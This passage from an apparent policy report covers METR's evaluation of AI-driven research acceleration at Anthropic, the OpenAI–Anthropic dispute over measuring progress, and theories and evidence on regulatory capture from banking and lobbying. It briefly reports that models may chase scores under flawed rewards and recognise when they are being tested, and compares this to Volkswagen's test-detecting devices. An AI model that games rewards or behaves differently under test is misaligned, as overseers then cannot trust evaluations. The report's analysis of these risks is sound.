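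McCandlish responded publicly on 5 November, the day METR published its conclusions. He agreed with many of them but did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. As responsible scaling officer, he was one of the two people who would determine that.

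Crossing the threshold would have required an external review of any heavily redacted risk report and, in some circumstances, triggered the promises about delays. It would also have made the industry-wide recommendations relevant, including security strong enough to resist most states. It would not have forced Anthropic to stop. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would voluntarily delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved its safeguards. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

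### What an invited evaluator can publish

METR depended on Anthropic for access to study the company. Anthropic chose what data to share, excluded some sensitive topics from the interviews and could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

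Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check but thought it was the right choice, partly because the details were commercially sensitive and partly because they could show others how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, since a public explanation of how to double the pace of AI progress could make the problem worse. But it doesn't explain why nobody outside could see the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence.

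METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's policy also bars reviewers with a financial stake in the company. But a company can decline to invite an evaluator back, and an evaluator that studies several companies has a lot of access to lose. For an earlier METR report on the dangers of AI agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each approve which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, though they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

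Despite this dependence, METR wrote that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", an awkward finding two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Outsiders learned that METR disagreed with the company but could see little of the evidence for its view. More people inside Anthropic could see the equivalent evidence in the company's own reports. Since July, however, the company has had to show the complete version to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance.

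### Which quantity should companies limit?

A limit on progress also needs a measure that companies can share. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go beyond it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He did not give a value for the limit.

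Researchers calculate this loss on text the model hasn't seen:

loss = −(average of the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token)

A loss of 0.99, about that of GPT-3.5 in 2022, means that a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37 per cent. At 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics, the probability is 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 per cent. He argues that unexpected abilities come mainly from reducing the loss, and that later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has.

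In his reply on 4 December, Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. His objection about reinforcement learning rests on figures such as these for four OpenAI models, which IT之家 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

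Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't capture advances made after pretraining. He and Kaplan disagree about which omission matters more. A loss limit would restrain pretraining, the stage that Pachocki thinks produces surprises, even if AI discovers new ways to pretrain models. Kaplan worries that it would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's tests, its larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones, although Kaplan cautioned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

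Kaplan preferred a combination of measures: benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This combination would cover more of the risk but would be harder to turn into one limit that everyone could check. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus wasn't sure that loss was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because companies now gain so much from using compute more efficiently.

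A limit on pretraining loss would have constrained OpenAI little before 2026 but could now constrain it a lot. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. Under such a limit, OpenAI could still improve its models through reinforcement learning, which seems to have produced most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Publishing the figures also showed competitors how far OpenAI's research had got.

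Kaplan's measures would restrict Anthropic too. METR had just found that AI was speeding up the company's research, with much of the speedup coming from unreleased models, so a limit on that acceleration or a delay before internal use could slow Anthropic considerably. A limit on benchmark scores might restrict it less, because METR says Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. If so, they would reach a given score later than equally capable models from competitors.

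Each company also has an advantage in measuring the quantity it prefers. OpenAI calculates its loss on its own private code, and other developers' losses aren't directly comparable unless they use the same data and split text into tokens the same way. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, only because OpenAI let it use the data. Kaplan's capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes results for models that outsiders can't test without the company's permission.

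## What do salience and intensity of preference each predict?

OpenAI and Anthropic each argued for a measure of progress that it was well placed to report. If a company gets the threshold it wants, either low salience or unequal intensity could explain why nobody stopped it. Economists and political scientists have studied both since the 1950s, mostly without AI in mind. The two explanations predict different winners and suggest different ways to help the losers.

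### Concentrated stakes

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) starts from the fact that people benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped. Someone who expects to gain a few dollars from a rule has little reason to spend an evening supporting it, since one more letter will hardly change the result. When only five companies are affected, each has a large share of the total at stake and knows that the campaign may fail without its help. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) draws the usual conclusion that the public's scattered interests won't motivate voters enough to compete with a regulated industry.

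The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it mainly serves them. Voters choose representatives rather than individual policies, and most people would rather not spend their time learning about each policy. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while most of the people each favour would have harmed don't know about it. Stigler's main example was the American quota on imported oil, which he said cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. He thought voters would have rejected it in a direct and informed vote.

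Stigler describes politics as a filter that lets through strong preferences, including many held by minorities, and blocks weak ones. He thought that more would get through if citizens could get information or express their wishes more easily. Salience is low when information is hard to get. If expressing a preference is hard, people whose preferences are weak stay silent, even when they are well informed. Stigler's theory therefore contains both explanations, salience and intensity, without separating them.

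One of Stigler's examples was a technical threshold, the maximum weight of a truck. By the early 1930s every American state limited truck weights, and the railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their business. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more, because those trucks competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found higher limits where farmers had more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (trucks competed less over long distances), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The railways and farmers had intense interests, but the effect of road quality also fits a public purpose, since heavy trucks damage poor roads.

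Stigler's general claim goes further than this evidence supports. A ProMarket retrospective lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in his article. Stigler was more careful about how groups organise, calling it only a plausible conjecture that concentrated industries can put more resources into a campaign.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson allowed for more varied outcomes. His grid sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many:

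| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other, as AI companies and publishers might over copyright duties | Entrepreneurial politics: a strict threshold for a few companies passes only if a campaigner or politician takes up the cause |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the few usually win, for example an exemption that suits them | Majoritarian politics: parties and public opinion decide, for example on paying for a public testing centre out of taxes |

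Stigler's theory fits client politics best. Most thresholds in AI law instead impose costs on a few companies to benefit many people, a situation in which Wilson expected success to depend on a political entrepreneur. The entrepreneur can draw attention to an issue or do work that others won't, so a successful campaign doesn't by itself show whether attention or effort had been missing.

### Quiet politics

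In his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. He found that the managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four countries. The closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), sums up the finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

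Culpepper argues in the chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* that if neither voters nor the media care about an issue, a party gains nothing by becoming expert in it or by fighting managers over it. Politicians and reporters then defer to the managers, who know the subject, and governments hand the drafting to committees that include managers. A review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), describes a 1997 Dutch committee that was chaired by a former chief executive and had no union members. Companies largely ignored its forty recommendations. Culpepper argues that this suited the managers, whose priority was keeping their takeover defences.

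Once the public becomes interested in an issue, journalists have an incentive to learn its technical details, and politicians to compete over it. Managers' expertise and contacts then give them less influence.

Ten years later, Culpepper (2021) qualified the theory in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*. Expert committees still favour business, but the bias is open to challenge when companies disagree with each other. Powerful unions can also benefit from private deals, as they have in Denmark. Business can still win when an issue gets publicity. For example, Swiss business associations helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms.

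Culpepper defines salience as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues", which covers both noticing an issue and caring about it. Evidence that business loses on salient issues could therefore be explained by either attention or intensity of preference. Separating the two requires defining salience as attention alone.

### The intense minority

Robert Dahl raised the problem of intensity in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Majority rule counts a person who barely prefers a policy the same as one who cares about it passionately. Dahl thought the problem was most serious when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority opposing it, and he attributed the American Civil War to intense preferences over the western lands.

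Seth Hill has since argued that elections favour such minorities. He sets out the theory in *Frustrated Majorities* (2022) and in an article, *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (2022). The model in the article has two candidates who want only votes, and three voters. Two of the voters prefer one policy and the third prefers another, and everybody knows this. A voter who cares little has an intensity of 1, and one who cares a lot has an intensity above 2. Chance also affects how people vote, but a candidate who adopts a voter's preferred policy becomes more likely to win that vote, in proportion to the voter's intensity. Suppose the high value is 3:

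Only the minority voter cares a lot: 3 against 1 + 1 = 2

One of the majority voters also cares a lot: 3 against 3 + 1 = 4

Both candidates do better by siding with the minority in the first case and with the majority in the second. Candidates can't observe intensity directly, and voters have a reason to exaggerate it. People who care a lot therefore prove it by giving up time or money, such as by donating, protesting or volunteering. In a later chapter, *Model Extensions* (2022), Hill finds that candidates might side with an intense minority whatever its size relative to the majority.

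In this model the minority can win even though everyone knows what the majority wants, so more publicity would not help the majority. The result is not necessarily bad, because in the first case the minority gains 3 and the majority loses 2, which makes the total higher than under majority rule.

The model is about voters, and five companies have very few votes. It applies to thresholds only if companies can offer politicians something else, or if officials give weight to strong feelings as candidates do. Stigler's article supports the first possibility, since he thought that a party needs resources as well as votes and that an industry can provide both.

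### The two explanations in numbers

Suppose officials must choose between a strict threshold and a lax one. The strict threshold would cost five firms $20 million each, or $100 million in all. It would benefit 50 million people by $4 each, or $200 million in all, for a net gain of $100 million. Suppose also that officials favour whichever side has more money at stake, but count only the people who have noticed the issue and acted on it.

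If acting costs nothing, everyone who notices will act:

public interest in play = 50 million × share who notice × $4

The salience explanation is that people would act if they knew. If 0.1 per cent of the population notices, 50,000 people with $0.2 million at stake face firms with $100 million at stake, and the firms win. If 60 per cent notices, 30 million people have $120 million at stake, and the public wins. The result changes when half the population has noticed.

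To illustrate the intensity explanation, now suppose that acting costs each person $5, perhaps for the time it takes to read a draft and write a letter. Anyone with $4 at stake would lose a dollar by acting, even if success were certain. No member of the public acts, so the public interest represented is zero whether 0.1 per cent or 60 per cent of people have noticed. The firms still act, because $5 is trivial next to $20 million.

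The public's position is even worse under Olson's argument. If one person's letter has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the matter, it is worth less than half a cent to the writer, so even a very small effort or expense would deter someone who cared only about the $4.

But an average of $4 can hide large differences. Suppose 20,000 people fear a catastrophe so much that the strict threshold is worth $6,000 to each of them. Together they have $120 million at stake, enough to outweigh the firms even if the other 99.96 per cent of the population does nothing. Groups like this exist. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) found evidence of "issue publics", groups of people with settled views on one subject, though these were smaller than earlier work had suggested.

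### When influence counts as capture

In the example, a lax threshold would be bad for the public. If the strict threshold were worth only $1 to each person, or $50 million in all, a lax one would be better, and the same lobbying would push officials towards it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test for telling such cases apart. Someone who alleges capture should:

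1. state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute and show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the group's interest;
3. show that the group meant to bring about this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The test applies to campaigners as well as companies. If the 20,000 people in the example got a threshold so strict that its harm to everyone else outweighed its benefits, that could also be capture.

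Much earlier research would fail this test. Stigler argued in a later note that scholars should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that every rule has winners, so anyone who looks for them will find them. A company may also benefit by mistake or coincidence. If a rule stays unchanged for years, the beneficiaries may be protecting it, but it may also be popular or hard to amend.

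The hardest part is usually stating the public interest. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests using the purpose of the law as passed. That works fairly well for decisions made after a law is in force. For example, if legislators wanted to cover the most advanced models, an official who set a threshold that missed most of them would have moved away from the law's purpose. The approach works less well when a group has already shaped the law.

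Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, a rule does less good than it should but is still better than no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the rule. They add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get a rule weakened. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and concludes that legislators should write fewer laws about particular technologies. But if companies mostly use their influence to weaken rules, fewer rules could give them what they wanted.

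A group can also influence officials without offering them anything. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He cites an experiment in which researchers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz. Other participants then offered the stars more money, although the labels were effectively random. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so an official meeting a bank's representative might well have been meeting a former or future colleague.

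Cultural capture need not favour industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom probably joined because they wanted to protect the environment. An AI agency that recruited mainly from safety research groups could likewise come to share those groups' outlook.

This theory is extremely hard to test, because officials influenced in this way believe what they say, and there are always several possible reasons for a belief. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) "completely" concedes the problem. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test as before, so a shared outlook counts as capture only if the group deliberately cultivated it and the public lost as a result.

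### Expertise and copying

Two other explanations could account for the same thresholds. One is that officials may depend on whoever understands the subject, as Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023. Expertise is also part of Culpepper's theory, as Morgan and Ibsen (2021) note in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, but he expects it to matter much less when the public takes an interest. If officials can't judge the technical questions without help, they will still need the same experts when the public is paying attention.

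Drafters may also copy a number from an earlier law or paper, because copying saves work and previous use makes the number easier to defend. Whoever chose the original number could then influence many later rules without trying to. The original rule may still have been captured, and a company may later defend a copied number that suits it. But each new law would not meet the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture unless someone had acted to get the number copied or kept.

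### Where the predictions differ

| | Low salience | Unequal intensity | Dependence on experts | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A burst of publicity | The threshold moves towards what the public wants | Little changes | Little changes until officials find other experts | Little changes unless someone proposes a new number |
| Committed non-commercial groups | They usually lose to business while few people are watching | They win when they care and spend enough | They win when they know more | They win if they supplied the original number |
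| Two intense groups in opposition | They settle the matter privately | They compromise or block each other | The better-informed group wins | The old number survives |
| Headline numbers and obscure counting rules | Companies do better on the obscure rules | Companies do best where they have most at stake | Companies do best on the most technical rules | Both follow earlier texts |
| The most useful remedy | Publicity and open records | Money for the weaker side and cheaper ways to take part | Technical staff and laboratories for the government | Written reasons and regular reviews |

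The effect of publicity is hard to interpret because it can change several things at once. A scandal makes people notice an issue, but it can also make them angry, and campaigners then offer them a letter that takes a minute to send. In the example, the scandal might raise the share who notice to 60 per cent, raise the value of a strict threshold to $6 and cut the cost of acting to $1. If officials then chose the strict threshold, an observer couldn't tell which change had mattered.

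People who already knew about the issue provide a better test, since low salience can't explain their inaction. Another test is whether the change in the threshold lasts after the publicity ends. If attention alone moved it, companies should then win back some of what they lost. The change should last longer if the scandal led people to found an organisation with permanent staff.

Many people vote anyway, so they could punish a politician over a threshold without bearing the extra $5 cost. Politicians might therefore respond to publicity even if nobody wrote a letter. But each person has one vote to cover every issue, and someone with $4 at stake is unlikely to put the threshold ahead of taxes or health care. Politicians therefore have little to fear unless voters' preferences about the threshold are fairly intense.

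Victories by campaigners can also be hard to interpret. If a research charity keeps getting the thresholds it wants in obscure committees, its success counts against the idea that only business benefits from low salience. But it doesn't show that the charity won because it cared intensely, since it may also employ the best experts. Cases in which a group cares intensely but knows little, or knows a lot but has nothing at stake, are better for separating the effects of intensity and expertise.

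When two groups with intense preferences oppose each other, the rest of the public may still be left out. Suppose publishers would gain $90 million from the strict threshold, in addition to the public's $200 million. The firms and publishers would then be almost evenly matched, and the outcome may be a compromise even if nobody else acts. Stigler expected organised opponents to weaken, delay or prevent a rule in this way. In *The Invisible Hand of Politics*, McMurray (2025) models politics as a tug of war in which opposing efforts cancel out and are wasted, and finds that making it easier to take part can even leave people worse off.

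In practice, the distinction matters most for the choice of remedy. A government could address low salience by publishing drafts, minutes and the names of those who asked for changes. If the problem is unequal intensity, these documents might help the firms most, because they would pay someone to read every page. Funding an organisation to represent everyone else would then be more useful. A $1 million budget would cost each of the 50 million people two cents instead of $5. But somebody would have to make sure that the organisation represented them, and people who won't spend $5 to influence the threshold probably won't spend it on supervising their representatives.

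## What have studies of other technical rules found?

Regulators in other fields have been setting obscure numbers for decades, and researchers have checked who got what they asked for. The closest parallel to an AI threshold is probably the amount of capital a bank must hold. Capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, absorbs losses before the bank fails. Banks prefer to hold less of it because borrowing is cheaper, and a tiny cut in the requirement can be worth billions of dollars to a large bank.

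### Letting banks measure their own risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from rich countries, agreed on the first international minimum in 1988:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

A company loan had a weight of 100 per cent, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for every $100 million it lent. Government bonds had a weight of zero, so the bank needed no capital for them. In 1998 the committee began to replace this accord with Basel II, which it promised would at least maintain the overall level of capital.

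Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, used documents and interviews to trace why Basel II broke that promise. The main reason was that large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. One official study predicted that these banks' minimum capital would fall by an average of 15.5 per cent. A later one predicted a fall of up to 26.7 per cent, and a rise of 1.7 per cent for banks without such models.

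The Institute of International Finance, a lobby for large American and European banks, had been asking for this since November 1997, ten months before the committee announced its review. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve doubted that the banks' methods were good enough, and the first draft in 1999 contained only a few paragraphs on the idea. By the middle of 2000, every member of the committee supported it. Smaller banks found out from the second draft in 2001. By then, according to an officer of one of their associations, the approach was "already set in stone".

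The large banks also got lower risk weights for securitised loans, which are bundles of loans that investors buy in slices. The first draft gave the safest slices a weight of 20 per cent. The final accord cut this to 7 per cent for banks using their own models but left it at 20 per cent for other banks. On $100 million of these slices, a large bank needed $560,000 of capital and a small one $1.6 million.

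Lall attributes the large banks' success to early information more than to money. A former chairman of the committee had co-founded the institute, and a later chairman was a close friend of its managing director. The five American banks with the most influence held only 36 per cent of the country's deposits. Lall argues that arriving early helped so much because nobody could effectively undo the deal afterwards. National legislators usually had to endorse it but couldn't follow the technical detail.

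### How often the banks won

Lall chose provisions that explain why Basel II failed, and the large banks naturally did well on those. *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and found that the banks' unprecedented access often did not give them influence. When they did have influence, it sometimes made the rules stricter. An earlier study, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level. It found that the campaigns depended heavily on whether businesses opposed each other.

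Roman Goldbach counted how many of its proposals each participant got into Basel II. International banks got 17 of 43 (40 per cent), American regulators 18 of 36, and the committee itself 28 of 45. This supports Young, but a count gives a trivial definition the same weight as a bank's right to use its own risk model. The banks could lose most of their proposals and still win the ones worth the most money.

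These studies relied mainly on public documents and on what participants said later. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) instead used leaked information about the positions that American, British, French, German and Japanese regulators took in private. It compared these with banks' positions on 30 issues from Basel II and its successor, Basel III. If a country's largest banks opposed a rule, its regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose it. Smaller banks had no such effect, even in countries where together they were more important to the economy. The Basel Committee needed unanimity, and it weakened or delayed 11 of the 30 proposals.

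Haselmann and colleagues think regulators most likely sided with large banks because of the banks' influence, though they concede that they can't rule out other explanations with their data. If regulators had been worried about the harm a large bank's failure would do to the whole country, they should also have paid more attention to small banks where those banks mattered more, and they didn't. The tendency to side with large banks was also strongest among regulators who had once worked for them.

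### What the financial crisis changed

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, presidents and prime ministers took up the issue of bank capital. The G-20, a forum of the leaders of major economies, demanded higher capital, a limit on total borrowing and extra requirements for the largest banks. The Basel Committee had not changed any of its rules since the crisis began in 2007, but in July 2009 it tightened the rules on trading, and that December it published the proposals that became Basel III. The head of the banks' institute complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda".

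Public pressure weakened in 2010 as growth returned, and the details went back to the committee's closed meetings. Lall compares what the banks asked for with what they got:

| Proposal | What large banks wanted | What the committee decided in 2010 and 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Much higher minimum for the best-quality capital | A small increase | From 2 to 4.5 per cent, or 7 per cent with an additional buffer, fully in force only in 2019 |
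| A minimum ratio of capital to total assets, without risk weights | A non-binding ratio | 3 per cent, non-binding until at least 2018 |
| Enough cash and saleable assets to survive a short crisis | A milder imagined crisis and a longer list of assets that count | Both changes |
| Extra capital for the largest banks | A non-binding requirement | 1.5 to 3 per cent, outside the binding minimum; Federal Reserve economists had suggested up to 7 |

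The committee had independent expertise. The institute forecast that raising capital requirements by 2 percentage points would shrink output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1 per cent by 2015. In its own study, conducted with another international body, the committee estimated the loss at 0.38 per cent over five years, about an eighth as much. It nevertheless decided against a much larger increase a month after publishing the study.

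The banks recovered some but not all of what they had lost, so whether the crisis had a lasting effect depends on what Basel III is compared with. Lall compares it with its creators' aims and calls it a failure. But even the 4.5 per cent minimum was more than double the pre-crisis one, and the committee had also tightened the definition of capital. Commain (2022) points out that Basel III also introduced demanding new tools that the financial industry had strongly opposed.

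That is roughly the result to expect if a lack of public attention had protected the banks, but the crisis changed other things at the same time. People lost jobs and savings, so they cared more as well as knowing more. The crisis also moved the decision to elected leaders and then back. Lall's article appeared in 2011, too early to show how the new rules worked in practice.

Culpepper and Taeku Lee have since studied corporate scandals in several countries for their 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash*. According to an interview with them, the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, scandals often rouse the public, but policy doesn't always change, especially in the United States.

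### Comments on American rules

American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and invite comments, which gives researchers a written record of who asked for what. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments.

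One reason may be that businesses write the comments an agency can't ignore. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their findings, *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments, which the agency had to answer to satisfy the courts, and dominated its informal meetings. Thousands of identical letters from the public would give the agency little to answer. Public pressure through Congress may not make up for this. According to *Policy Influence*, a study of such letter campaigns, public interest groups run most of the campaigns, but legislators side disproportionately with coalitions led by business.

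Companies get another chance to influence a rule when the White House's budget office reviews it. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) analysed more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. A rule was more likely to change if only business groups lobbied the office, but there was no such pattern when only public interest groups did. Some of this could be because companies have more reason to request a meeting when they think the office is already open to a change.

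### When business loses

The results look very different for laws that a parliament debates. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 lobbying positions, and placed each position on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed the final result and what would have happened without a new law. A group succeeded if the law moved policy closer to its position:

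success = |position − result without a law| − |position − final result|

One dispute was about how much noise car tyres may make. Manufacturers wanted no new limits, which was also the outcome if no law passed, so their position and the no-law outcome were both at 0. Environmental groups were at 100, and the final result was at 75. Each group's score is its distance from the no-law outcome minus its distance from the final result, so manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75 and environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

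Overall, 65 per cent of citizen groups gained and 12 per cent lost, while 39 per cent of business lobbyists gained and 44 per cent lost. Business lobbyists averaged about +10 on issues with little conflict between groups and −9 on issues with a lot. They averaged −3 where the European Parliament shared the power to legislate and +24 where it mostly just gave an opinion. Differences in expertise don't explain the business losses, because the officials rated the typical business lobbyist and the typical citizen group as equally knowledgeable.

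The scoring puts groups that want no change at a disadvantage, because they can't score above zero. More than a third of the business lobbyists were in that position, but Dür and colleagues got similar results when they removed all such groups. A more serious limitation is that, with six exceptions, they included only proposals that at least two of five newspapers had mentioned. That leaves out most of the obscure rules on which Culpepper expects business to win.

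In the United States, money is a surprisingly poor predictor of lobbying success. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for four years. They interviewed more than 300 people and collected data on 2,221 major players, according to the university magazine Endeavors. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. On most measures of wealth, the richer side won about half the time.

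Baumgartner and colleagues explain this partly by how alliances form. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, and a strong campaign attracts strong opponents. Even a campaign with no organised opponents can fail. Telephone companies, for example, recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to help them abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills, but the tax was still in place at the end of the study period.

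But a stable policy may already favour whoever won the last dispute over it. Groups with more resources can also work on many issues at once, according to a later article on Good Authority, a political science website. A citizen group has to save its effort for the biggest issues, so it may never take part when officials settle a small technical point.

### Who organises first

Takeover rules are the kind of quiet issue that the European study mostly missed. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares four countries, which is useful because managers didn't want the same thing everywhere. France and Germany ended up with different arrangements, and Culpepper traces the difference to their managers. He argues that managers owed their influence to lobbying skill and other people's deference to them rather than to campaign donations. In Japan, loyal long-term shareholders had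 protected companies from unwanted buyers, but that protection disappeared between 1996 and 2005, according to *Managers, Bureaucrats, and Institutional Change in Japan* (2012).

His main contrast is with executive pay, but the comparison is imperfect because executive pay and takeover rules differ in how much people care about them as well as in how much people notice them. Anyone can understand a chief executive's $20 million salary and be angry about it, whereas few people would be angry about voting rights in a takeover even after a patient explanation.

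Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in several countries for *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They asked about three private bodies: the International Accounting Standards Board, and ISO and IEC, which write most international product standards. European companies had more influence over product standards, while American companies had more over accounting standards. The same economies were competing in both fields, so something other than size and wealth must explain the difference.

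Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how each country organises its standard-setting. European countries each have one main body for product standards, which tells companies about new proposals early and takes a single position abroad. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, so American companies often learned of proposals late and took several different positions. In accounting, however, the United States had a single strong body, while Europe was divided. This agrees with Lall's account of the small banks, which had good arguments and plenty of members but got involved after the decision was made. The surveys rely on companies' own judgement of their influence, though.

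### What these studies can't observe

Nearly all of this research relies on what groups say they want, and lobbyists have reason to ask for more than they expect to get. Suppose a company tells officials that it wants no new rule, at 0 on the European scale, but actually prefers a mild rule at 30. If the final law is at 30, the company's measured score is −30, but its true score is +30 because it got exactly what it wanted. Haselmann and colleagues avoided this problem for regulators, but they still had to take the banks' positions from public responses.

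The studies also mostly begin once there is a proposal. If a company persuades officials to drop an idea before they publish a draft, there is no comment to count or change to measure. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen list this among the objections to their own result in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. It could bias the count in either direction. Companies may have won their most important disputes early, or the surviving proposals may be ones they had little influence on from the start.

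None of the studies measures salience and intensity separately. The European study comes closest, because it recorded both press coverage and conflict between groups. More coverage made no difference to a group's success on average, while conflict made business groups less successful. But the analysis didn't test whether coverage affected business groups in particular, and most of the proposals had already been in the news. It also assumed that all the prominent lobbyists cared about the same amount, so it couldn't test intensity. To test both properly, researchers would need to ask people whether they had heard of a rule and what they would give up to change it, tell some of them about the rule, and then see whether officials responded.

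### What carries over to AI

The clearest parallel is with banks that calculate their own risk. Before the financial crisis, some large banks reported capital of 10 per cent of their risk-weighted assets when it was only 2 per cent of their total assets, according to an economist whom Lall cites. AI companies likewise run and interpret many of the tests that determine which safeguards they need. The simple ratio of capital to total assets was meant to catch errors in the banks' models, and a compute threshold could help catch errors in capability tests, though less effectively.

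Companies can also design products to behave differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, and the 2015 scandal led to billions in fines and closer scrutiny of emissions rules, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *New book Pepper Culpepper how corporate scandals could save democracy* notes. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested even if nobody designed it to.

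These statistics are less useful for AI because there are so few leading companies. An average over 1,043 lobbying positions is little help in predicting what five companies will do, especially when they disagree, as OpenAI and Anthropic do over how to measure progress. Small banks also had the knowledge and motive to oppose large ones, even if they did so late, and few organisations have both in frontier AI. But AI companies have many business customers who could lobby alongside them. Pagliari and Young found in *Leveraged Interests* that financial firms gained influence by allying with other businesses that a rule would affect indirectly.

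When technology changes quickly, a rule's effect can change even if the status quo wins and the text stays the same. A capital requirement of 4.5 per cent means much the same after ten years if its definitions don't change. A threshold of 10^26 operations loosens as training becomes more efficient, even if nobody lobbies to change it. A study like Baumgartner's would count this as "no change" and miss the loosening, which is the most important development.

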